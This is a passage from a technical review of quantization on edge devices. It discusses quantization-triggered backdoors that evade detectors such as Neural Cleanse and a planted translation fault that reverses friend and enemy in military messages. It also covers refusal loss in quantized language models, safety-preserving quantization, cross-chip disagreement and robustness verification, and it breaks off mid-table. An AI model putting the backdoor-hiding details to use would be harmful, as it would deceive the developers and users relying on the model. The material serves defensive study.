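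The patch sizes suggest why Neural Cleanse failed. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the patch for the backdoored class had a size of 216, against a median of 282 across the classes. On the INT8 model, the search ended at 27.9 for every class, so the backdoored class no longer stood out. Pandey and Ye attribute this to the flat steps that rounding creates. This is gradient masking again, but here it hinders the defender. Accuracy and the trigger's success were the same as at full precision, so the model had barely changed.

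The INT4 results fit this explanation. Pandey and Ye simulated INT4 by rounding the weights and then calculating in floating point, so the search could still use gradients. It found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%. A defender could scan an INT8 model in the same way, using a floating-point copy that holds the rounded values.

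Pandey and Ye advise developers to run backdoor detectors before quantization. This suits ordinary backdoors but would miss dormant ones, which become active only after quantization. Ma and colleagues ran four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on full-precision models with dormant backdoors, and none detected them. Two of the four also missed the backdoor after quantization. Scanning both versions of a model covers more cases than scanning either one, but a clean result is still weak evidence of safety.

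### When the device uses a different quantizer

An attacker who publishes a model may not know how its users will quantize it. Dardini and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker guesses wrong. They used two translation models, NLLB (1.3 billion parameters) and M2M100 (1.2 billion), and planted a fault that swaps friend and enemy in military messages translated from English into Ukrainian. For example, "Friendly forces approaching from north" becomes a warning about hostile forces.

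The fault was built for INT8, and the models were then quantized in four ways. NF4 and FP4 are 4-bit formats with unevenly spaced values, and NF4's 16 values are spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually have. The table shows the percentage of friend-or-enemy terms that came out reversed.

| Model | INT8 | NF4 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 84.0 | 46.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
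| M2M100 | 86.4 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The number of bits doesn't explain these results. In NLLB, the fault kept about half its strength in one 4-bit format and nearly vanished in two others, while in M2M100 it nearly vanished in all three. A different way of hiding the fault raised NLLB's NF4 figure to 71.8% but M2M100's only to 7.3%. A manufacturer that quantizes one model for several devices could therefore ship the fault on only some of them, and a test on one device would not show whether the others have it.

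The figures for individual combinations are uncertain. In the paper's main experiment, INT8 quantization of NLLB reversed 56% of the terms, not 84%. The training and test messages were also synthetic, and their regular wording may have made the fault easier to plant than with real messages.

The attack also lowered the models' translation scores by 5 to 6 points at full precision, where the models reversed no terms. INT8 quantization lowered the scores by about as much again. A developer who compared the quantized model's translations with the original's, especially on critical words, would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

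Hong and colleagues had found similar variation in image classifiers. Backdoors built for per-channel scales also worked with per-tensor scales, but the reverse was not true. Two quantization methods that remove extreme values left the trigger's success rate at about 99% at 8 bits and 71% to 74% at 4 bits. A third method, which chooses scales to minimise the overall error, cut the rate to about 25%, but it rose back to 88% when the team turned off activation clipping. Switching to a less common quantizer may defeat a backdoor, but a developer can't know whether it has without testing the quantized model.

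### Why a language model can lose its refusals and keep its quality

Quantization can make a language model less safe even if nobody has tampered with it. Models on edge devices usually run without server-side filters, as Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MOMAT*, so a model's trained refusals may be the only barrier to a harmful answer.

Most post-training methods are designed to keep the quantized model's outputs close to the original's on average over a sample of ordinary text. Refusals can depend on small differences that hardly affect this average. Suppose that, after a harmful request, a model assigns 52% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 48% to one that begins an answer. If rounding moves three percentage points from the first word to the second, the order reverses. Every later word depends on the first, so the whole reply changes from a refusal to an answer. In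 an ordinary sentence, the same shift might only replace one suitable word with another.

Kharinaev and colleagues described this effect in a 2025 study of how different quantization methods change the safety and reliability of language models. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the study found that quantization could remove refusals while the model's perplexity stayed low, meaning it still predicted ordinary text well. On sensitive prompts, the quantized model could return to the words it would have chosen before its safety training. Wee and colleagues also cite a related finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that quantization could bring back up to 83% of the sensitive information a model had been trained to forget.

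Wee and colleagues also found that a smaller average error did not make a model safer. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with several objectives. The version with the smallest output error scored 57.2 on SafetyBench, a test of whether a model recognises unsafe content and behaviour. The version with the best perplexity scored 58.0, and one designed to protect safety scored 60.1, although its perplexity was the worst of the group.

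### Which quantized models refused less

Kadadekar compared six models from four families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The quantized versions used GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ. GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, supports precisions from 8 bits down to about 2. AWQ and GPTQ are widely used methods for producing 4-bit weights.

The study looked for quantized versions that would pass a quality test despite refusing fewer harmful requests. It flagged those whose quality had fallen by no more than 2 percentage points and whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10. Nine of the 45 versions met both conditions, and a tenth narrowly missed the quality limit. BERTScore, the quality measure in the table, compares a model's text with a reference answer.

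| Model | Quantization | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
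| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The smallest model, which is also the easiest to fit on a phone, had the largest losses, but its BERTScore rose by more than 8 points. Compression is unlikely to have produced a real improvement of that size, which suggests that BERTScore is a poor guide to quality as well as safety.

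Refusals held up well in many other versions. The next table gives the largest change in refusal rate for each format. This time, a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. Rejected versions failed the study's combined safety checks.

| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
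| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

These results don't support the general claim by Li and colleagues that quantized models are far more vulnerable than full-precision ones. From 8 to 5 bits, no GGUF version changed by more than 3 points. At 4 bits, GGUF versions changed little but some AWQ and GPTQ versions lost most of their refusals, so the method mattered more than the number of bits. In the small INT4 test by Huang and colleagues, refusals changed by at most one prompt in ten, which is also consistent with a loss that depends on the method and the model.

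The measurements have weaknesses. By the judge's labels, no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit Llama-3.2-1B in the first table would not have reached the 10-point limit. For one model, the judge and a simple search for refusal phrases gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Kadadekar had a second language model relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the judge's on 90% of them, and all ten flagged versions stayed flagged, but no people checked the labels. The tests used single English prompts, so they don't cover long conversations or other languages. The results are strong enough to show that some popular 4-bit versions lose many refusals, but not to give a reliable figure for any one format.

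Rounding error inside the models did not distinguish safe versions from unsafe ones. In both, the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. The wording and length of refusals were a better sign. Versions that refused less often also gave longer refusals with more varied openings. A score based on these changes identified all ten flagged versions and rated 23 of the 45 as low risk. Kadadekar developed the score on the same 45 versions, so developers would have to recalibrate it before using it elsewhere, and they would still need to test refusals directly.

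### Adding safety to the quantization objective

Wee and colleagues try to prevent the loss by changing what the quantization method optimises. Their method compares the quantized model with two full-precision references, the finished model and the same model before its instruction and safety training. It minimises

KL(p_finished ‖ p_quantized) − α · KL(p_earlier ‖ p_quantized)

Each p is a model's set of probabilities for the next word, and KL is a standard measure of how much two such sets differ. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the finished model, and the second, which is subtracted, pushes it away from the earlier one. The first term covers the 500 words with the highest probability in the finished model, and the second covers the 500 words on which the finished and earlier models differ most. Without these limits, and with α at 1, perplexity rose from about 8 to 69,000,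 which means that the model had stopped working.

The table shows SafetyBench scores with both weights and activations at 4 bits.

| Model | Before safety training | Finished, 16-bit | Best standard 4-bit method | 4-bit with the safety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The safety term recovered about half of the loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B, most of the small loss in Llama-2-7B and a tenth of the loss in Qwen2-7B. It adds no work on the device, but it increased the time to quantize Llama-2-7B on a data-centre graphics processor from 22 to 26 minutes. The developer also needs a copy of the model from before its safety training, which is often available for open models.

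The gain for Llama-3.1-8B may be slightly overstated, because Wee and colleagues report scores for several values of α and several word counts on the same model and benchmark, and the settings they chose gave the best result. Other settings scored between 57.0 and 59.7. SafetyBench measures whether a model can recognise unsafe content, not whether it refuses harmful requests. On Qwen2-7B, the team also tested attacks that try to force an answer, and the safety term gave better resistance than the standard methods.

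### Realigning a model while quantizing it

Developers often train a finished language model further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals, especially if the data contain some harmful examples. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair this damage.

Inside a well-aligned model, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different activations. Further training blurs the difference, and *Q-realign* restores it by adjusting the scaling and clipping that quantization applies anyway. For each layer, a simple classifier trained on the original aligned model gives every prompt a score, w·h + b, where h is the layer's activations. The method then treats the two kinds of prompt differently:

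- For harmless prompts, it keeps the quantized layer's output close to the unquantized one, which preserves the model's usefulness.
- For harmful prompts, it minimises log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), which pushes the score up. A score of −2 gives a penalty of 2.13 and a score of 2 gives only 0.13.

A lower harmful score in the next table means a safer model. The additional training data was 5% harmful for the first row and 10% harmful for the other two. The repaired models use 8 bits for weights and activations.

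| Model | Harmful score before repair | After repair | Accuracy before repair (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.4 | 7.9 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

The repair took about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. It needs a set of harmful prompts but no model answers to them. The improvements are large, but they don't show that the method can reverse a loss caused by rounding, because the damage came from the additional training and Kadadekar found little loss of refusals at 8 bits. The comparison models also stayed in floating point, so the main results don't separate the effect of the repair from that of ordinary 8-bit quantization.

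In this case the quantized model is safer than the original, so a safety test run before quantization would underestimate its safety. The repair and a tampered quantization tool both work by choosing among many quantized versions that perform almost equally well on ordinary inputs.

A separate guard can work even if quantization weakens the model's own refusals. Li and colleagues propose one that compares each prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless requests before it reaches the language model. The guard turns prompts into numbers with a second model, which has 300 million parameters and stays at full precision. At 32 bits per parameter, that model alone would take about 1.2 GB, more than half the memory an app can count on in a typical phone.

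## Does the same quantized model give the same answers on every device?

Not always. Devices can differ at every stage between the camera and the model's answer:

| Stage | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | Sharpness, colour and noise |
| Image processing | Colour correction, lens correction and noise reduction |
| Compression | File format, quality setting and the software that decodes the file |
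| Quantizer | Number format, scales and the method of choosing them |
| Compiler | Which operations it merges, replaces or moves to another processor |
| Integer kernel | How it adds the products, rescales the total and rounds |

The lens, image processing and compression affect the model's input. The quantizer, compiler and kernel affect the function that the device computes.

Accuracy is a poor way to detect differences between devices. Two devices that each classify 750 of 1,000 images correctly may be right about different images. The agreement rate, the share of inputs on which both devices give the same answer, shows whether their answers differ.

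### Five phones in front of one screen

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic measurement of how a model's answers vary across real phones, in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a dark room and used them to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. They then ran MobileNetV2, with identical weights, on all the photos.

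Accuracy was similar across the phones, at 59% to 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the images, the model classified at least one phone's photo correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. Cidon and colleagues call this percentage "instability". Even with a single phone, the results could differ. When an untouched Galaxy S10 took two photos about a second apart, the model labeled one a water bottle and the other a bubble.

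To find the causes, the team changed one stage at a time. The compression and image-processing tests started from raw photos, which only two of the phones could supply.

| What changed | Accuracy (%) | Instability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (three settings) | 54.0–54.5 | 7.6 |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9–55.2 | 9.7 |
| Image processing (ImageMagick or Photoshop) | 54.8 and 50.0 | 14.1 |
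| Processor and operating system | – | 0.6 |

Image processing had the largest effect, but the test used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, in place of phone software, because phones don't give access to their full processing. Part of the effect was that the model was less accurate on Photoshop's versions of the photos. Going by the figures, it got only the ImageMagick version right for 9.5% of photos and only the Photoshop version right for 4.7%.

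In the processor test, five other phones received identical image files. The small disagreement between their answers arose because two of the phones decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixels. The disagreement disappeared with PNG files, which store exact pixel values.

Using raw photos and the same conversion software for both phones reduced instability by only 11.5% on average. The phones may already have processed their "raw" photos, and their lenses and sensors also differed. Cidon and colleagues left the effects of lenses and lighting to future work.

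They had more success with fine-tuning, which trained the model to treat two versions of a photo alike. The training error was

L = L₀(x) + α‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

L₀ is the usual classification error, x is a Samsung photo, and x′ is an iPhone photo of the same picture or an artificially distorted copy. The function f gives the features that reach the last layer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos left 7.2% instability between the two phones. Adding the matching iPhone photos cut it to 3.9%, or to 4.2% with just ten iPhone photos per class. Using distorted copies with a related penalty gave 4.5% and required no new photos.

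The paper's reported reduction of up to 75% appears to be relative to the model before fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the best reduction was 46%. The test covered only two phones and five kinds of object, so a third phone might benefit less.

### The same file on different chips

In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute ruled out camera differences by giving several chips the same 1,000 images. Each chip ran the same INT8 file of ResNet-50, which included the quantization scales. The table shows how many images received the same answer from both chips being compared.

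| Pair | Integer kernel | Full precision | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson main processor, Raspberry Pi 5 | Same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano, Raspberry Pi 5 | Different | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M Nano, desktop Intel processor | Different | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, desktop Intel processor | Different | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson graphics processor, Jetson main processor | Different | 1,000 | 961 |

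The Jetson's graphics processor and main processor are on the same chip, yet they disagreed about as often as processors from different manufacturers. The disagreements had little effect on overall accuracy. In INT8, the two processors gave different answers on 39 of 1,000 images, but the graphics processor classified only 12 more images correctly (76.2% versus 75.0%).

Speed varied much more. Compared with full precision, INT8 made the model about twice as fast on the Raspberry Pi and the Jetson's main processor, but about 1.7 times slower on the other two processors, which lack instructions for adding several 8-bit products at once.

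Shin tested one unit of each device and measured INT8 agreement with just one network. Only one pair of devices shared a kernel, so the perfect score for shared kernels comes from a single comparison. The devices also ran different versions of ONNX Runtime. Shin argues that this didn't matter, because full-precision answers agreed across all the versions and the pair with perfect INT8 agreement used two different versions. But the i.MX8M Nano ran an older version than either device in that pair, so a change in ONNX Runtime's integer code could explain some of the Nano's disagreements.

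### How rounding separates two chips

After adding up its products, a kernel rescales the total and rounds it to an integer. Suppose the total is 2,592 and the kernel divides it by 64, which gives 40.5. A kernel that rounds halves to the nearest even number stores 40, while one that always rounds halves up stores 41.

Some software rounds halves to the nearest even number, and some always rounds them up. According to NVIDIA's *Quantization Workflows*, the TensorRT compiler primarily rounds halves to even, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. In *Can you change the CUDNN rounding mode for convolutions?*, the developer Uncle_Joe describes a mismatch between this rule on a graphics processor and integer code on a main processor. The integer code adds 32 to the total and then drops the last six bits, which divides the total by 64 and rounds halves up. A total of 2,592 divided by 64 is 40.5, which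 the integer code would round to 41 and the graphics processor's rule would round to 40.

Two kernels can store different integers even if they follow the same rounding rule. If they store the multiplier with different precision or apply the scales in a different order, one may get 40.4999 and the other 40.5001, which round to 40 and 41. The next layer multiplies this difference by its weights, which can push other values across a rounding threshold. The final answer changes only if the accumulated difference is larger than the gap between the scores of the top two classes.

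Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, isolated this effect by swapping one INT8 kernel for another on a single graphics processor while keeping the language model, prompts and settings the same. Each kernel reproduced its own results exactly after a restart, but the two kernels produced different text for all 64 prompts in the largest test.

The kernels could differ only in how they applied the scales and rounded the result, because integer addition gives the same total in any order and no total could overflow. Each product was at most 16,256 in size, so a 32-bit total could hold more than 130,000 of them, far more than any layer needed. The layer outputs never differed by more than one step of the 16-bit output format.

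Such small differences mattered when the model's top two candidate words had nearly equal scores. In randomly chosen pairs of one changed word and one unchanged word, the changed word had the narrower gap between its top two candidates 94% of the time.

Integer addition is not always exact on some desktop and server processors. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, describe an instruction on x86 chips, the family that includes Intel's, which adds two products and stores the sum in 16 bits. The largest number it can store is 32,767. If the products are 200 × 90 and 210 × 90, the true sum is 36,900, but the chip stores 32,767, which is 4,133 too low. Another kernel might pair each of these products with a smaller one and lose nothing. Newer x86 chips have an instruction that avoids the problem by adding in 32 bits.

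### Does the processor matter?

Cidon and colleagues found that the processor had no effect, while Shin found that chips disagreed on about 4% of images. The two results are compatible because Cidon and colleagues appear to have run their model in floating point. Shin's chips disagreed only in INT8 and agreed on every image at full precision.

The percentages also measure different things. Instability counts images that the model gets right on one of several phones and wrong on another, while Shin counts every difference between two chips, including two different wrong answers. Comparing 14% with 4% doesn't show how much cameras matter relative to kernels.

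The chips may have computed different numbers even though their answers agreed at full precision. Shin describes the full-precision results as "bit-identical" but compares only the top answers. In *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021), the outputs of nine processors fell into at least four groups that differed in their exact bits. Such differences are usually too small to change an answer. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), changing only the device changed none of 128 answers from each of two families of text models.

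INT8 can be more consistent than full precision. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran MobileNetV2 and a version of ResNet-50 on two Raspberry Pi models whose processors use different kernels. In INT8, each network's outputs were identical to the last bit on both devices for all 500 images. Every intermediate result they recorded, on a sample of 50 images, was also identical. In a separate test with a small network on one processor, switching the kernel library left the INT8 scores unchanged but changed the full-precision scores for all 1,000 images, though it never changed the top answer.

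Two devices running different kernels can agree on every input if the kernels add exactly and rescale in the same way, so Shin's conclusion that the devices must run the same kernel is too strong. The two Raspberry Pi kernels both came from the XNNPACK library, which probably helped them agree.

In Shin's table, lost sums may explain some of the desktop Intel processor's disagreements, because it lacks the newer 32-bit instruction, and the software version may explain some of the i.MX8M Nano's. Neither problem affects the comparison between the Jetson's two processors, which still shows 39 differences. But that comparison is between two whole software systems, so the compiler may have contributed as well as the kernel. NVIDIA's *Explicit Quantization* warns that bit-level accuracy is "rarely possible" when TensorRT optimises a quantized network.

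The way activation scales are chosen can affect a model's output even on one device. Some software computes the scales while the model runs, using all the inputs in a batch. On the phones in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, changing the other seven texts in a batch slightly changed the model's probabilities for all 64 test texts. With scales fixed in advance, the results on the phones' main processors stayed identical to the last bit.

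### NPUs that need their own quantizer

The common INT8 file failed on both NPUs in Shin's study. Qualcomm's Hexagon, an NPU for phones and cars, ran the file without an error message but did not use the scales stored in it, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The same file scored 75.3% on a desktop processor, and the unquantized model scored 74.5% on the NPU, so the fault lay in how Qualcomm's software handled the scales. When Shin used Qualcomm's own quantizer, accuracy rose to 73.5% and the model ran faster.

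The compiler for DEEPX's DX-M1 rejected the same kind of file with an error. DEEPX's quantizer produced a working model with 76.6% accuracy. That model gave the same answer as the INT8 model on the main processor for 939 of 1,000 images, but the two models used different quantization scales, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the kernel.

A refusal is inconvenient but safe, because the developer has nothing to release. A test that only checks whether the model compiles and runs would not detect the Hexagon failure, but even a short accuracy test on the device would.

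Different quantizers can also give very different results when they work as intended. Shin compared two quantizers on DETR, an object detector, with most of its transformer layers left at full precision. The first lowered the detection score by 36.9%, while the second left it almost unchanged despite quantizing more of the network. Shin attributes the gap to how the quantizers set activation ranges. The first used the most extreme values in its sample, so a single outlier could make the quantization steps coarser for all the other activations. The second used a running average, which reduces the influence of outliers. The two tests also used different numbers of images and different resolutions, but these differences probably don't explain a gap this large.

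*Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four NPUs from three manufacturers, using the same original models and the same 1,024 images to set the quantization ranges. With basic INT8 settings, a model that locates people's joints scored between 49.7 and 58.5, depending on the NPU, against 59.4 at full precision. The accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 stayed between 77% and 79% in every configuration. A manufacturer that tested its chips only with a classifier could miss a large difference on a harder task.

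The manufacturers' recommended quantization and compiler settings improved accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of NPU and model. Their complete pipelines, which also replace the code that prepares the image and interprets the output, reduced the total time in all 12 but lowered accuracy in 8 compared with the basic settings. A developer who chooses the fastest option may therefore lose accuracy without noticing. Image preparation alone can affect accuracy more than quantization does. In one of Shin's tests, a different way of resizing and cropping images changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, while quantization lowered it by 0.12 points.

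These differences remain even when developers use a single framework. *ExecuTorch* (2026) describes PyTorch's software for running models on devices, which has a separate quantizer for each family of chips. The quantizer for Arm's NPUs uses 8-bit integers or mixed precision, while the formats for Qualcomm's NPUs include 16-bit activations with 4-bit weights.

Even the computer that runs the quantizer can affect the result. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) reports that the language-model program llama.cpp wrote slightly different files on ARM and x86 machines for some formats, because llama.cpp searches for the scales in floating point. Its 8-bit files were identical on both. A developer can avoid this by quantizing once and sending the same file to every device that accepts it.

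### Faulty operations and silent substitutions

Devices can also disagree for reasons other than rounding. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for larger errors by joining pieces of about 4,000 real networks into 100,000 artificial ones. They ran these with random inputs on five kinds of accelerator and compared the outputs with those of an NVIDIA chip, ignoring tiny differences. Among the networks that ran on all five, outputs differed for 0.2% on AMD's chip, 0.4% on Intel's, 5.1% on Huawei's and 14.1% on a Mac.

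Some of the causes were software bugs. On the Mac, an operation that adds padding around an array could overwrite the existing values if the padding was very large. Another turned "not a number" values into zeros, so a later check could miss a failed calculation. Compiling the networks for speed also failed for about 2% of them on the Mac and Huawei platforms, and about 1.1% gave different results once compiled.

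These were data-centre and desktop accelerators running unusual networks, so the percentages don't predict how often a camera or car would make errors. The study does show that a less mature platform can produce errors much larger than rounding differences. Huawei's and Apple's platforms also lacked many of the operations that quantized models use, so a developer might have to rewrite a model to run on them.

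Software can also switch to another kernel without notifying the developer. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra set ONNX Runtime to use XNNPACK, and it accepted the setting but ran its default kernels. In Shin's study, a missing file made a model run on the CPU instead of the GPU, which increased its running time from 0.41 to 11.83 milliseconds. Anyone comparing devices needs to record which kernels ran, not just which ones they selected.

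### Remedies and their costs

**Using each manufacturer's own quantizer** is often the only way to get a working model on an NPU, and it corrected both failures Shin found. But each chip then receives different integers, so the developer has to test each version separately. A backdoor that depends on the quantizer could also be active on one chip but not on another.

The Raspberry Pi results suggest that a company could get identical INT8 answers across many ARM processors by running the same model file with the same kernel library. However, it would give up the speed of NPUs and graphics processors, and a vehicle would lose some of the protection it gains from redundant computers of different designs.

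In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) made two kernels on one graphics processor agree exactly by using quantization scales that are powers of two. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so it normally causes no rounding error and the order of the multiplications doesn't matter. The kernels produced identical text for all eight prompts on each of three models, compared with none of the eight with ordinary scales. Perplexity changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%, so the models predicted text about as well as before.

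Rounding each scale to a power of two made Shin's Raspberry Pi and desktop processor agree less often. They agreed on 958 images with the original scales, 919 when Shin rounded to the nearest power of two, and 869 when Shin always rounded up.

For example, rounding a scale of 0.005 up to the next power of two gives 1/128 (about 0.0078), which makes the grid over 50% coarser. Rounding it to the nearest power of two gives 1/256 (about 0.0039), which covers weights only up to 0.496 and clips the larger ones. In Shin's model, rounding to the nearest power clipped 41,447 weights, while rounding up clipped none.

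Shin concludes that the two kernels still rescaled differently and that the coarser grid made each disagreement larger. Exact halves did not cause the fall, because the number of values close to a half hardly changed. Lost 16-bit sums probably did not cause it either, since larger scales produce smaller integers and should make such losses rarer. The test covered one network and one pair of processors, so power-of-two scales might still work for kernels that rescale by an exact shift.

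**Training one model for many compilers.** Quant-Trim, the method that Dhahri and Urban developed at the optics company Zeiss, tries to make a full-precision model less sensitive to the choice of quantizer. It makes two changes to training:

- It introduces rounding gradually. The network computes with x + λ(x̂ − x), where x̂ is the rounded value and λ rises from 0 to 1. For a weight of 0.237 that rounds to 0.235, the network uses 0.236 when λ is 0.5.
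- It regularly clips the largest weights in each layer, for example the top 5%. If this lowers the largest weight from 0.635 to 0.254, the INT8 scale falls from 0.005 to 0.002, and the remaining weights get a finer grid.

Dhahri and Urban trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ran it on unnamed NPUs. The table compares two of them. The error is the average squared difference between the model's scores on the device and its scores at full precision.

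| NPU and training | Accuracy on device (%) | Error in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| B, ordinary | 64.3 | 0.040 |
| B, Quant-Trim | 64.6 | 0.013 |
| D, ordinary | 62.7 | 0.021 |
| D, Quant-Trim | 65.1 | 0.016 |

The gap in accuracy between the two NPUs shrank from 1.6 points to 0.5. But the paper compares each device only with the full-precision model, so it doesn't show how often the two devices give the same answer. Clipping may have made all the scores smaller, which could partly explain the smaller errors. Dhahri and Urban describe the method as work in progress. Its advantage is that the developer trains the model only once and the device does no extra work, but each manufacturer's compiler still produces a different quantized model.

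A device can also withhold low-confidence answers, because most disagreements occur when the top classes are close. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's small network, INT8 changed 27 of 1,000 full-precision answers, and ignoring answers with a full-precision confidence below 0.5 removed every disagreement. This works less well for differences between cameras. Cidon and colleagues found that most photos whose answers varied between phones had low confidence, but for a noticeable group the model was very confident about one phone's photo and not about another's.

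## Can the robustness of a quantized network be proved?

The robustness of a quantized network can be proved, but so far mainly for small networks and small changes to one input at a time. A proof has to cover every change the attacker could make, unlike a test with known attacks.

Verification tools usually check local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, within a radius r, if no permitted change to x alters its answer:

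f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r

In the studies below, pixels are 8-bit integers, so a radius of 1 lets each pixel change by one brightness step out of 255. A standard picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. With up to three permitted values for each pixel, there are up to about 10³⁷⁴ pictures, far too many to test one by one. A proof covers only one picture and its neighbours, so researchers repeat the check on many test images. A network's certified accuracy is the share of those images that it classifies correctly and for which its robustness is proved.

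### Why a proof for the original may not carry over

Suppose that a network has two inputs and two output neurons, A and B, and picks the one with the higher score:

A = 0.44x₁ − 0.36x₂

B = −0.44x₁ + 0.26x₂

Both inputs are 1, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. A leads B by 0.88x₁ − 0.62x₂, which is smallest when x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 1.1. A still leads by 0.11 there, so this network is robust at this input. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 changes the lead to 0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂.

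| Weights | Inputs | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 1 | 0.08 | −0.18 | A |
| Original | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.00 | −0.11 | A |
| Rounded | 1 and 1 | 0.00 | −0.10 | A |
| Rounded | 0.9 and 1.1 | −0.08 | −0.03 | B |

An attacker can now change the rounded network's answer, but an accuracy test would not detect this because the network still gives the right answer for the original input.

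### Exact integer arithmetic in a logic solver

A logic solver searches for values that meet a list of conditions. To check one image, the tool has the solver search for an altered version that lies within the radius and makes the network give a different answer. If the solver finds one, it is an adversarial example. If the solver shows that none exists, the network is robust at that image.

The solver also needs an exact description of the network's arithmetic. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe each neuron in three steps:

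1. total = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b
2. rounded = ⌊total / 2ᵏ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down
3. output = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, rounded))

The solver treats every number as a string of bits and turns each addition and multiplication into logical conditions on those bits. The resulting formulas are very large, so Henzinger and colleagues first estimate the range of each neuron's values. If a neuron's sum can never reach the clipping limits, the solver can ignore the clipping. It can also use fewer bits when the range is small. A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers normally needs 23 bits, but 11 are enough if the sum always stays between −1,000 and 1,000. The solver also reuses multiplications, for example by doubling 3x to get 6x.

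With all three shortcuts, the solver completed 318 of 391 checks on a 6-bit network for handwritten digits. Without the first shortcut, it completed only 88. Leaving out either of the others reduced the total by at most three. Completed checks took a median of 5 seconds and an average of 90. The solver completed every check at a radius of 1 but only 56% at a radius of 4.

### Integer linear programming

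Integer linear programming looks for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Rounding isn't linear, so the tool that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) present in *QVIP* replaces it with yes-or-no variables:

1. It lists the integers t₁ to tₖ that a neuron can output and gives each one a variable v, which is 0 or 1.
2. It requires v₁ + … + vₖ = 1, so that exactly one integer is chosen.
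3. It sets the neuron's output to t₁v₁ + … + tₖvₖ.
4. It adds two inequalities that keep the neuron's weighted sum within half a step of the chosen integer, or beyond the limit if the output is clipped.
5. It requires the network to choose a different class, and asks the solver for a solution.

A 6-bit neuron can need 64 of these variables, but range estimates can reduce the number here too. For example, if a neuron computes (9a − 20b)/16, where a lies between 6 and 14 and b between 0 and 6, the result is between −4.1 and 7.9. Rounding and clipping at zero turn this range into 0 to 8, so 9 variables are enough.

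The table compares QVIP with Henzinger and colleagues' solver on 6-bit networks for handwritten digits. It shows the percentage of checks that each tool completed, with either a proof or an adversarial example, within two hours on a single processor thread.

| Hidden neurons | Radius | Logic solver | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
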